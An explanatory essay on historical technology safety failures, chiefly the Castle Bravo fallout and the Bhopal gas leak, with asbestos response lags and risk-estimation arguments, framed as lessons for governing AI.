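# Historical technology safety failures and their lessons for governing AI

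## What counts as a safety failure, and how the cases can be compared

Powerful technologies have often harmed people unintentionally. A bomb test dropped fallout on inhabited islands, a pesticide plant leaked gas into a city at night, and ordinary trades slowly killed their workers. A safety failure is serious, unintended harm of this kind that better prediction, working safeguards or earlier action could have prevented or reduced. Engineers, historians and regulators who study such failures repeatedly ask whether people knew of the danger in time.

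The cases differ in how much people knew beforehand. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, did not foresee how large the explosion would be. At Bhopal, in Victorian factories and in climate policy, someone knew a good deal about the danger before the worst of the harm, and the problem was what others did with that knowledge.

### The four main cases

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected roughly 6 megatons and got about 15, because their calculation left out a reaction in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

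On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, while several safeguards were out of service. *Bhopal*, an early article on the decisions behind the leak, estimates that at least 1,750 people died, and probably as many as 2,500. The sociologist Charles Perrow gives a range of 4,000 to 10,000 deaths in *Accidents, Normal*.

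In Victorian Britain, match makers, potters and textile workers fell ill from phosphorus, lead and dust. Doctors and factory inspectors could identify the diseases and often their causes, but production continued for decades under weak rules or none.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how changes in atmospheric carbon dioxide would alter the Earth's temperature. Governments agreed on their first climate treaty in 1992, and no institution could make every large emitter act on scientists' findings.

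Even within one case, people disagree about what anyone could have known. Perrow judges the Bhopal accident clearly avoidable and blames large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. *Bhopal* questions more generally whether anyone can know enough in advance about a complex chemical process to design a totally safe plant. Both may be right, because a plant that nobody could make perfectly safe can still have an accident that its managers could easily have prevented.

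### Hazard, risk and safeguard

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a kitchen floor or a tank of toxic gas. It can also be a process, a phenomenon or a human activity, according to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the United Nations glossary for disaster work. The glossary excludes armed conflict, a distinction that is also useful for classifying Castle Bravo. The fallout from that hydrogen bomb test was a safety failure because nobody meant to hurt the islanders it fell on, whereas dropping the bomb on an enemy city would have been an act of war.

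Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk*, guidance from Ireland's workplace regulator, uses spilled water to distinguish hazard from risk. If a barrier is put across the doorway, the water is still there, but hardly anyone will slip on it. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a guide from a professional body for safety specialists, adds that mopping up the water removes the hazard, and the risk with it.

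The definition of risk that the Irish regulator calls the most common includes only the likelihood of harm, while IOSH's definition also includes its seriousness. Including seriousness matters especially for rare disasters, because if risk were only likelihood, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruised knee would be as great a risk as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a poisoned city.

A safeguard is a device, procedure or rule meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as the barrier across the doorway or a smoke alarm. Perrow writes that every part of a system can fail, so people add spare parts, buffers and alarms that tell operators to step in. But safeguards are parts too, and they can fail without looking broken, as a smoke alarm does when its battery is flat.

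Irreversible harm is harm that withdrawing the technology cannot undo. For example, a musician who has lost hearing over twenty years of concerts does not regain it when the amplifiers are switched off. Product regulators apply a related test to single injuries. The 2021 risk lexicon from OPSS, the UK's product safety office, refers to European guidelines that grade an injury partly by whether the victim can recover from it.

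The harm from a slow disease can become irreversible before anyone is visibly ill. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of fourteen hazards, describes "pipelines" of consequences that were already set to unfold over decades by the time people understood the danger. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears on average about forty years after the victim first breathes the fibres, so a ban protects only people who have not yet inhaled them. The 1992 climate convention gives irreversibility legal weight by including a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" among its grounds for acting before the science is certain. This is one version of the precautionary principle.

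### Three dates and the years between them

Response lag is the number of years between the first credible warning of a harm and the first control that reduced it. Suppose a tenant tells her landlord in March that the stair rail is loose. He agrees in May, pins up a notice in June, and screws the rail back to the wall in October. If people keep leaning on the rail after the notice goes up, the lag is seven months, because the notice did not reduce the harm.

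The landlord's story contains the three dates that make cases comparable: the first credible warning, official recognition (when a public body accepts that the harm is real) and the first effective control. The European Environment Agency used a similar method, asking each of its authors when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what costs and benefits followed, and what lessons one could draw. Official recognition needs a separate date because it can come long after the scientific evidence. German authorities made lung cancer from asbestos eligible for compensation in 1943. The British government did not do so until the 1980s, and even then paid only if the victim also had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

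Asbestos in Britain shows how much the choice of dates matters. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the same European study, begins with Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 she reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs, and that a medical inspector had found its particles jagged and glass-like under the microscope. In 1906 a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing cover to asbestos workers. Britain's Factory Department had investigated in 1912 and 1917 but found too little evidence to take further action.

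Then two inspectors, Merewether and Price, studied 363 asbestos workers. They published in 1930. Of those with twenty years or more in the trade, 66% had asbestosis; of those with under four years, none had. Parliament's dust regulations came a year later, stricter ones in 1969, and the decision to ban every form of asbestos in 1998. Simple subtraction gives these lags:

| The clock starts with | Years to the 1931 regulations | Years to the 1969 regulations | Years to the 1998 ban |
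|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 33 | 71 | 100 |
| The insurers' refusals, 1918 | 13 | 51 | 80 |
| Merewether and Price, 1930 | 1 | 39 | 68 |
| The main mesothelioma paper, 1960 | – | 9 | 38 |

A civil servant in 1931 could have claimed that the government acted within a year of learning the facts. A critic who counts from Deane would put the delay at a third of a century, or at a full century if they count until the ban. All three figures are correct, but they are based on different start or end dates.

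Much depends on what makes a warning credible. Deane had no medical standing, and Gee and Greenberg grant that her contemporaries might not have considered her an expert. They still start with her because the annual reports that carried such observations circulated widely among politicians and nobody refuted them. This seems the better choice, because a warning has to give people good reason to investigate, even if it does not prove the harm, and in this case they could have investigated. In 1906 the London doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The inquiry did not try to find out whether the other nine had died.

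The delay in responding to a harm should also be measured only from a warning about that harm. Deane warned of lung damage but could not have warned of mesothelioma, which researchers linked to asbestos only in 1959–60. The European Environment Agency uses "ignorance" for cases where nobody has thought of the harm, "uncertainty" where people know the harm but not its probability, and "risk" where they know both (a narrower use than the ordinary one). It dates the end of ignorance about mesothelioma to 1959. The hundred-year lag between warning and ban is therefore a fair measure for asbestosis but not for mesothelioma, although Gee and Greenberg add that firm action against dust to prevent asbestosis would also have reduced the harm from mesothelioma.

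The end date needs as much care, because it depends on which workers are counted. The 1931 rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. Dust levels did fall in the regulated workshops, so 33 years is a defensible lag for the people who worked there. The rules did not protect insulation workers, who cut and fitted the finished product and breathed more dust. For them the lag lasted into the 1980s, more than eighty years after Deane.

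The harm caused by delay can at least be estimated. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, cited by Gee and Greenberg, compared the Dutch asbestos ban of 1993 with a hypothetical ban in 1965, when most experts already accepted the evidence on mesothelioma. The earlier ban would have spared about 34,000 victims, compared with an expected total of 52,600 from 1969 to 2030. Because the figure is a projection sponsored by a campaigning organisation, it is useful as little more than an order of magnitude.

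Hindsight distorts all such dating. The European Environment Agency told its contributors to judge decisions by "the spirit of the times", yet several had taken part in the disputes they described. Greenberg, for example, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency also chose hazards that had turned out to be real. Anyone who looks back from a known disaster will notice an inspector's warning in an old annual report but overlook the warnings about dangers that came to nothing. In 2001 the agency looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary and found no example it thought solid enough to print. Its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), did examine such cases and concluded that they were few. That is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from the same institution, and an early starting date may still make a danger look more obvious than it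 was at the time.

Starting dates are open to argument in other cases too. For CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, the European Environment Agency counts from 1974 but allows that others may see missed clues before then. For climate change, Arrhenius's 1896 calculation is a debatable starting date because it estimated warming but did not warn of harm. Castle Bravo has no earlier possible date, because no one warned of the larger explosion before it happened.

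### Sudden accidents, slow harm, and who suffers

Safety failures can be sudden accidents, in which something visibly goes wrong at a particular moment, or slow harms, which build up while the technology works as its owners intend. Castle Bravo and Bhopal were accidents, while factory disease and climate change are slow harms, so a study of accidents alone would miss two of the four cases. Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* concerns accidents in systems that can kill hundreds of people at once. A *Book Review* of it, written for a university course, points out that the theory doesn't cover the main damage from burning fossil fuels, which is diffuse and comes from normal operation.

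Slow harms are also hard to assess because conditions change before the evidence arrives. Lung cancer appears some 20 to 25 years after a worker is first exposed to asbestos, so proof that the dust in a mill was deadly in 1950 would arrive around 1975. By then the mill would be cleaner, and its owners could say that the old conditions were to blame and the new ones were safe. Nobody could test that claim until the end of the century, when the mill would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They cite a 1964 case in which researchers used a study of workers at a regulated asbestos factory in Rochdale to support the view that the danger to life there might have gone completely. Britain's factory inspectors found no such fall in disease.

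The distinction is about how harm begins, and it is not always clear. Radiation from a single explosion can cause illness for years, and a plant's safeguards can deteriorate for months before a sudden accident.

Who is harmed matters as much as how fast the harm happens. Users buy the technology, operate it or work with it, while bystanders only live or happen to be where its effects reach. Perrow distinguishes operators, passengers, "innocent bystanders" and future generations, but the simpler division is enough for most of the argument. Users have some power to protect themselves. If airliners crashed often enough, people would stop buying tickets, and airlines know it. The families asleep beside the Bhopal plant were not its customers, so they could not put pressure on it by refusing to buy.

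This argument assumes that users know the danger and can afford to walk away. Neither might have been true of a Victorian match worker, so it would be wrong to treat her as a customer who had accepted a risk. One hazard can also harm both groups. The researchers Newhouse and Thompson studied 76 cases of mesothelioma from a London hospital's records and found that more than half the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who had. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory. A London surgeon died of the same cancer at 47 because damaged pipe insulation had shed dust in the tunnels under the hospital where he trained. Climate change mixes the groups further, since nearly everyone alive burns some fuel, but people not yet born will bear much of the damage.

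### Why writers on AI read these histories

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in 2026. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI has not yet changed any society that much, so writers on AI turn to older technologies. The European Environment Agency was in a similar position in 2013 with nanotechnology and mobile phones. It had "very little direct hindsight" about them, so it looked back to lead, mercury and DDT.

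The questions that divide the older cases also apply to AI. A frontier developer has to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, much as the bomb designers had to predict a yield. It may also learn that a product already earning money is causing harm, as factory owners did. People who never chose to use an AI system may still be harmed when it fails.

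## The Castle Bravo test and the reaction its designers left out

Castle Bravo was the first of six American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, in the spring of 1954. The United States had exploded its first thermonuclear device, Ivy Mike, there in November 1952. Mike weighed 80,000 pounds, filled a three-storey building and used refrigerated liquid fuel. For Bravo, the Los Alamos laboratory switched to a solid fuel containing lithium, hoping to make a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. The work was urgent because the Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear bomb in August 1953.

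*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reconstructs the test from the records of the joint military and civilian task force that ran it. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, and both institutions had an interest in how people tell the story. Kunkle and Ristvet defend the task force against several popular accusations but also fault some of its decisions.

### From the explosion to the evacuations

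The task force fired the device at 6:45 a.m. on 1 March, on an artificial islet on the reef of Bikini Atoll. It released 15 megatons, equivalent to the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. *Castle Bravo*, an anniversary article from the American think tank Brookings, puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) puts it at four to eight.

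In *Castle Bravo revisited*, Wellerstein (2013) calls six megatons the maximum prediction, but the task force's records include a higher figure. On 18 February, eleven days before the test, Los Alamos radioed the scientific leaders an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already used an even higher limit of his own to set aircraft distances and other protections for staff. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths on the morning of the test.

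The fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral, coated with radioactive debris. At around 10 a.m. a fine powder began to fall on Rongelap, an atoll about 125 miles to the east. Billiet Edmond, the schoolteacher, let his pupils out at 11:30 and they watched the powder whiten the leaves. According to Brookings, many islanders took it for snow, played in it and ate it. Jabwe, the atoll's health practitioner, had seen snow in Japan and thought the powder was more like cassava flour. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout, but Jabwe closed the wells and cisterns.

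An automatic radiation monitor stood on the neighbouring atoll of Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. It registered fallout at 1:18 p.m., and by 2:50 its pen had run off the top of the scale. The men had no training in what the readings meant. Their message reached the command ship at about four o'clock, shortly after an aircraft had reported clean air. The commanders thought the aircraft had checked the same area, but it had changed its route and never passed near Rongerik. Monitors of this type often broke down, so the commanders doubted the monitor.

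That evening the commanders asked for two survey flights, but both requests sat in the ship's radio room for about twelve hours. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the command had enough information by 9 p.m. to know it would have to evacuate both atolls. The next morning a radiation monitor, Captain Louis Chrestensen, flew to Rongerik, measured dangerous levels and started the evacuation without waiting for orders.

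The order to evacuate Rongelap came that afternoon. The ships were several hours away because the Navy's Pacific command had declined to keep any ready for evacuations. The islands' civilian administration also had to give permission. The last of 64 people left Rongelap by destroyer late in the morning of 3 March, two days after the powder began to fall. The destroyer also collected 18 people from a fishing party on Ailinginae, and another ship took 154 people off Utirik on 4 March.

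The task force did not evacuate Ailuk, an atoll with a listed population of 401. It expected the islanders to receive somewhat less than 20 roentgens (a unit of gamma radiation exposure) over their lifetimes. The limit for its own staff was 3.9. Two destroyers were available, and Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that an evacuation on 4 March would have cut the exposure to a third. They think one can argue that the decision was wrong. But evacuating people was also risky. Surf had nearly overturned two rafts of evacuees at Utirik, and Gordon Dunning, writing about the evacuations in 1968, asked how people would have judged them if islanders had drowned.

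Kunkle and Ristvet count 665 people as overexposed, which is exactly the sum of the 236 islanders whom the task force moved, the 28 Americans and the 401 people on Ailuk. If that is how they reached the figure, most of the overexposed were the people on Ailuk, whom nobody moved.

### Two kinds of lithium

Part of a hydrogen bomb's energy comes from fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together. The fusion reaction that starts most easily joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive and very scarce in nature, but it forms when a neutron strikes lithium. Natural lithium is a mixture of two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, which has one more neutron. Both can yield tritium:

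- lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium, releasing about 4.8 MeV
- lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron, absorbing about 2.5 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is the usual unit of energy for a single nuclear reaction. A slow neutron is enough for the first reaction, but the second needs a fast one to supply the missing energy. Deuterium-tritium fusion emits neutrons of about 14 MeV, far more than the second reaction needs, so lithium-7 is a better source of tritium than this requirement suggests. The second reaction also releases a neutron, which can strike another nucleus.

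Ord and colleagues write that the designers neglected the "decay" of lithium-7, a misleading word because lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when something hits it. They also say lithium-7 accounted for most of the explosion's energy. That could be true only indirectly, because Wellerstein attributes 10 of the 15 megatons to fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei.

About 40% of the lithium in Bravo's fuel was lithium-6, according to Brookings, so most of it was lithium-7, the isotope the designers had discounted. Their reason is less certain. A reader of Wellerstein's article quotes the historian Lorna Arnold, who wrote that Los Alamos had ignored the lithium-7 reaction and sent a warning that arrived too late. Wellerstein doubts this. As he understands it, the designers did not know how well lithium-7 would burn and were already planning to test it separately well before Bravo.

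The telegram of 18 February fits his version better, because people who had never thought of the reaction would have had less reason to allow for 15 megatons. But Kunkle and Ristvet do not explain how Los Alamos arrived at that limit, so the telegram is not conclusive. In either version, the best estimate was a model error, a prediction that fails because the theory or calculation behind it left something out or got something wrong.

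### The fallout forecast

The fallout forecast contained a separate error that had little to do with lithium. The forecasters had to estimate where the debris would start, how fast it would fall and which way the wind would carry it. They treated the cloud as a column 15 miles wide that ended at the bottom of the stratosphere, about 60,000 feet up. Air in the stratosphere mixes very little with the air below. Dust from the Krakatoa eruption of August 1883 was still at about 75,000 feet in late November. The forecasters expected the top of Bravo's cloud to remain aloft in the same way, thinning out and losing most of its radioactivity before it came down. Even if particles fell from that height, they would take at least twelve hours to land at the standard rate of 5,000 feet an hour, and the forecasters thought they would be harmless by then.

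The planners knew their evidence was thin and added three safety margins. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6 and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. They also included particles as small as 70 micrometres across, where earlier practice had stopped at 100, and this change alone doubled the zone.

None of these allowances corrected the actual mistake, which was about where the fallout would start to fall from. The head of the cloud spread to about 100 miles wide, and coarse grains of coral fell straight out of it. On Rongelap, scientists later found grains up to 500 micrometres across, about seven times the width of a human hair. Wellerstein explains that coral made the fallout worse because it shatters easily into pieces heavy enough to fall while still intensely radioactive. The task force knew that firing from a barge would reduce local fallout, and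 it fired four of the six shots that way. Bravo had to be on solid ground because its measuring equipment included vacuum pipes most of a mile long.

Before Bravo, scientists had few ground-level explosions to learn from. One was a 1.1-kiloton shot in Nevada in 1951. Months before Bravo, scientists at a naval laboratory scaled that shot's fallout pattern up to the yields planned for the Pacific, and the inhabited atolls lay well outside the danger area. After the test, the laboratory repeated the calculation with Bravo's actual yield, nearly 14,000 times that of the Nevada shot, and the atolls still appeared safe. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, later claimed that a simple extrapolation of this kind would have stopped the test. Kunkle and Ristvet use both results to show that he was wrong.

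Ivy Mike was far closer in size, at 10.4 megatons, but the planners drew the wrong lesson from it. Monitors found only traces of fallout on inhabited islands, and scientists never accounted for more than about 5% of the debris. Many officials concluded that Mike had produced very little fallout and that the rest of the debris had stayed in the stratosphere. Wellerstein thinks Mike produced a lot of contamination, much like Bravo. The wind carried it over open sea, and the monitoring seems to have taken place only on islands.

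Harold Plank, who directed the sampling aircraft at the Mike test, reported in a July 1953 letter that debris might have fallen from the stratospheric part of its cloud. The planners refused to treat it as proven that the stratosphere would trap debris, and they kept the rule that winds must blow the cloud away from inhabited islands. But they regarded fallout from the stratosphere as an academic question because it would take twelve hours to fall. Plank's letter, if it counts as a credible warning, came seven and a half months before Bravo.

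### Yield, wind or method

Kunkle and Ristvet blame the exposure mainly on the forecasting method, which left out the wide head of the cloud, though they give no percentages. They write that the high yield "only exacerbated the situation". They find that the winds were close to the forecast, about 10 degrees off in the important upper layers, though unluckily in the harmful direction.

This contradicts the first official explanation. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had not followed the predictions. The task force's weather officers objected that he had made them look bad. Commanders have also been accused of firing even though they knew low-level winds were blowing towards Rongelap. They did discuss such a wind, at around 10,000 feet, at the midnight briefing. But debris would sink through that layer in an hour or two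 and then meet trade winds that would carry it back towards Bikini.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that yield was secondary, citing Union, a later test of about 7 megatons. Its cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, so a Bravo of the expected size would also have had a broad cloud head. Their table of doses allows a further check. It gives the exposure of a hypothetical person who stayed on Rongelap throughout the tests fired at Bikini, although Rongelap was empty by the second test.

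| Test | Yield in megatons | Fired from | Exposure at Rongelap in roentgens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | reef | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | barge | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 | island | 6 |
| Union | 6.9 | barge | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | barge | 1.7 |

The Yankee test had nine-tenths of Bravo's yield but produced about a hundredth of the exposure, and the much smaller Koon test, on land, produced more than Yankee. Yield alone clearly did not determine what happened to Rongelap. Union supports Kunkle and Ristvet's claim about the shape of the cloud, but the exposure it caused was below the limit for task force staff, so it does not show that a smaller Bravo would have injured anyone.

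A crude calculation suggests that a 6-megaton Bravo would still have given the islanders about thirteen times the dose limit for staff. Their estimated dose was 130 roentgens, and reducing it in proportion to the yield gives about 52.

The evidence about the cloud is also indirect. Nobody surveyed the open sea after Bravo, and three organisations drew very different fallout maps that each roughly matched the island readings. An Air Force map placed most of the radioactivity in the stem of the cloud, which would make a shift in the wind a more plausible cause. Kunkle and Ristvet reject that map because water samples taken after Yankee showed a broad pattern, and because aircraft flying through similar clouds in 1956 measured much more radiation in the head than in the stem. This is good evidence, though it comes from other explosions.

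### Doses and illness

Task force scientists estimated in 1954 that the people on Rongelap had received about 130 roentgens, the fishing party on Ailinginae 80, the Americans on Rongerik 78 and the people of Utirik 17. These figures cover only gamma radiation from outside the body. Fallout that people swallowed or breathed in can give a much higher dose to particular organs, such as the thyroid, where radioactive iodine collects, so the figures are a poor guide to the later risk of disease.

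When they arrived at the naval base on Kwajalein, 18 of the 64 people from Rongelap complained of itching or burning skin and eyes, nausea or loss of appetite. Two to four weeks later, burns appeared where fallout had lain on bare skin, and the worst were on the tops of the feet. Some people lost hair. White blood cell counts fell, then began to recover in April. The Utirik group showed no acute symptoms.

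The later harm is harder to measure. Kunkle and Ristvet consider it "clear beyond doubt" that the Rongelap people, especially the children, suffered medically, and Wellerstein writes of considerable long-term harm. Brookings mentions birth defects but gives no rates or comparison group.

Army and Navy doctors had advised that the Rongelap islanders should receive no more radiation for at least twelve years. The islanders returned home after three, in June 1957, when gamma radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal background. Government scientists had begun to study them within days of the evacuation, and some islanders came to feel like guinea pigs. Kunkle and Ristvet find no plan from before the test for medical research on people, and Wellerstein agrees that the evidence does not support some people's claim that the exposure was deliberate.

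The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was about 85 miles east of the explosion and outside the official danger area. That area existed mainly to keep foreign observers away, so boats outside it were not necessarily safe from fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet's estimates of the crew's exposure range from 100 roentgens, from the residue left on the boat alone, to a maximum of 500. Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died on 23 September 1954, and his death added to the concern about fallout that led to the test ban of 1963.

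Brookings gives the cause of Kuboyama's death as acute radiation poisoning. American doctors at the time blamed an infection and excessive treatment, including at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. Two-thirds of the crew caught infectious hepatitis, so the treatment may well have done harm. But the American doctors worked for the government that had caused the exposure, and Kuboyama would not have needed treatment without the fallout.

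### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use Bravo to illustrate a general problem with estimates of very small risks. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The authors may have made a mistake, and the chance of a mistake could easily be greater than one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

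P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

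A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

The other number, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, is much harder to defend. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not by itself make the thing dangerous. If the chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. The final probability is only as good as that guess, so the formula is most useful for showing which number still has to be justified.

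They answer two objections. The first is that uncertainty could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. This is true in general, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The second is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is only a 10% chance that the method is right, the estimate still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

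Their main test case is particle physics. A safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle collider, put the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be alive to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the original limit still held despite the flaw.

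*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of an even smaller chance, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. A calculation can produce such a figure, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws of theory, model and calculation. They class Bravo as a failure of the model, because the physics was well understood but the designers' model of the explosion left out a reaction that mattered. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low because of a flaw in theory, since nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

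The fallout forecast fits the same description, and the planners had good reason to doubt their method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast gave Rongelap a one in 1,000 chance of dangerous fallout. The method was based on a small desert explosion and a large one whose debris had mostly vanished, so a one in ten chance that it was unsound would have been a low estimate. If an unsound method meant a one in five chance of dangerous fallout, the true risk was about 2%, roughly twenty times the forecast.

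Another calculation from the same weapons programme was right. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it could not, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. No nuclear explosion since has ignited the atmosphere.

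The 1942 physicists had an easier problem than Bravo's designers in one respect. They only needed to show that the reaction would lose more energy than it released, so they could choose assumptions that favoured ignition and check that it still failed. Bravo's designers needed to know how much energy would be released, and anything they left out would change that amount. But the physicists' correct answer is weak evidence of how often such calculations go wrong because, as with the collider, nobody would have survived to record an error.

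### Whether a margin of three would have been enough

Engineers often protect against unknown errors with a safety margin, designing for several times the load they expect. Bravo's yield was fifteen megatons, two and a half times the best estimate of six, so a margin of three on that estimate would have covered it. The same margin on four megatons, the bottom of Ord and colleagues' range, would have covered only twelve. The task force already had a margin of about this size for its own staff because Ogle had insisted on a high upper limit.

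The same margin would have done little to protect the islanders, because tripling the yield in the forecast would not have corrected the assumption that debris from the stratosphere was harmless. The margin would have had to apply to the width of the debris column, which nobody had singled out as doubtful. Tripling that width would have moved the edge of the danger zone outwards by about 15 miles, but Kunkle and Ristvet move it by 40 to 50 miles to represent the real cloud.

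Protection that did not depend on the forecast would have been better. Before Ivy Mike, planners admitted that they did not know how the fallout would behave, so they put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship and kept them there for three days. For Castle, the planners had a smaller budget and Mike had apparently done no harm, so they resolved to make every effort to avoid evacuations. Even without evacuating in advance, they could have kept a ship waiting near Rongelap. The islanders could then have left on the evening of 1 March instead of the morning of 3 March, if the commanders had believed the monitor on Rongerik.

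## Bhopal and the safeguards that were out of service

The designers of the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal provided several safeguards against a leak of methyl isocyanate. On paper, the people living beside the plant were better protected than the islanders near Bikini, who had little except a forecast. But when the gas leaked in December 1984, most of the safeguards were switched off, dismantled or too small.

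### Two weeks' supply of methyl isocyanate

The plant made Sevin, a brand of insecticide, by combining alpha-naphthol with methyl isocyanate (MIC), an intermediate that one unit of the plant produced and another used. Union Carbide India Limited, which was 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide, ran the plant. It first imported its MIC, then began making it at Bhopal around 1980 to avoid moving chemicals by lorry or rail, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014).

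Union Carbide made Sevin without MIC from 1958 to 1973, then changed its process for economic reasons, according to Eckerman and Børsen's *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* (2018). According to Robert Ayres and Pradeep Rohatgi's 1987 article *Bhopal*, another reason was that the older process would have required a stock of phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. But the Bhopal plant made phosgene anyway, because it is an ingredient of MIC.

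The finished MIC went into underground steel tanks. Keeping a stock let the MIC unit and the pesticide unit each run when the other stopped. The pesticide unit used at most three tonnes a day, so the 41 tonnes in tank 610 on the night of the leak would have lasted about two weeks. Union Carbide's manual warned that contamination was more likely in large tanks than in sealed drums, and that the possible loss was greater. The passage appears in *The Crime of Union Carbide 02*, by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that treats survivors.

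By 1984 the plant was losing money, and the company had decided to close it permanently on 31 December. MIC production ended in October. The staff meant to turn the remaining MIC into pesticide, but unrest and a curfew after the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi interrupted the work until the end of November, according to *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), an issue of the British engineering journal *Loss Prevention Bulletin*.

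### What happened in tank 610

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) boils at 39°C, and its vapour is twice as heavy as air, so it stays near the ground. MIC reacts with water to give off heat and carbon dioxide. It also reacts with itself to form a solid. This reaction releases more heat, and iron speeds it up.

Union Carbide's investigators worked out the sequence from the residue in the tank. Their March 1985 report, which British chemical engineers summarised that year in *Bhopal*, estimated that between 450 and 900 kilograms of water had entered the tank. The heat broke down chloroform in the tank into chloride, which corroded the steel, and the dissolved iron then accelerated the MIC's reaction with itself. Chloroform made up 12% to 16% of the contents, far above the 0.5% limit, because operators had run the purifying column too hot in October and sent the bad batch to tank 610 instead of the tank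 reserved for such batches. The temperature passed 200°C, and the pressure averaged about 13 bar, well above the 3.8 bar at which the tank's safety valve opened.

At about 10:30 p.m. on 2 December, workers began washing out pipes with a hose. At 11:00 a new shift found that the pressure in tank 610 was 10 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, when it was usually 2 or 3. Ayres and Rohatgi write that the staff thought the instruments were faulty, while Union Carbide's investigators write that the operator thought the reading was normal because it was within the permitted range. By 11:30 people's eyes were stinging. A worker found a drip and reported it, and the supervisor decided to deal with it after the tea break.

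Soon after midnight the pressure in the tank rose past the top of the gauge's scale, the tank rumbled and the safety valve opened. Gas poured out of a vent about 30 metres above the ground for up to two hours and settled over the city while people slept.

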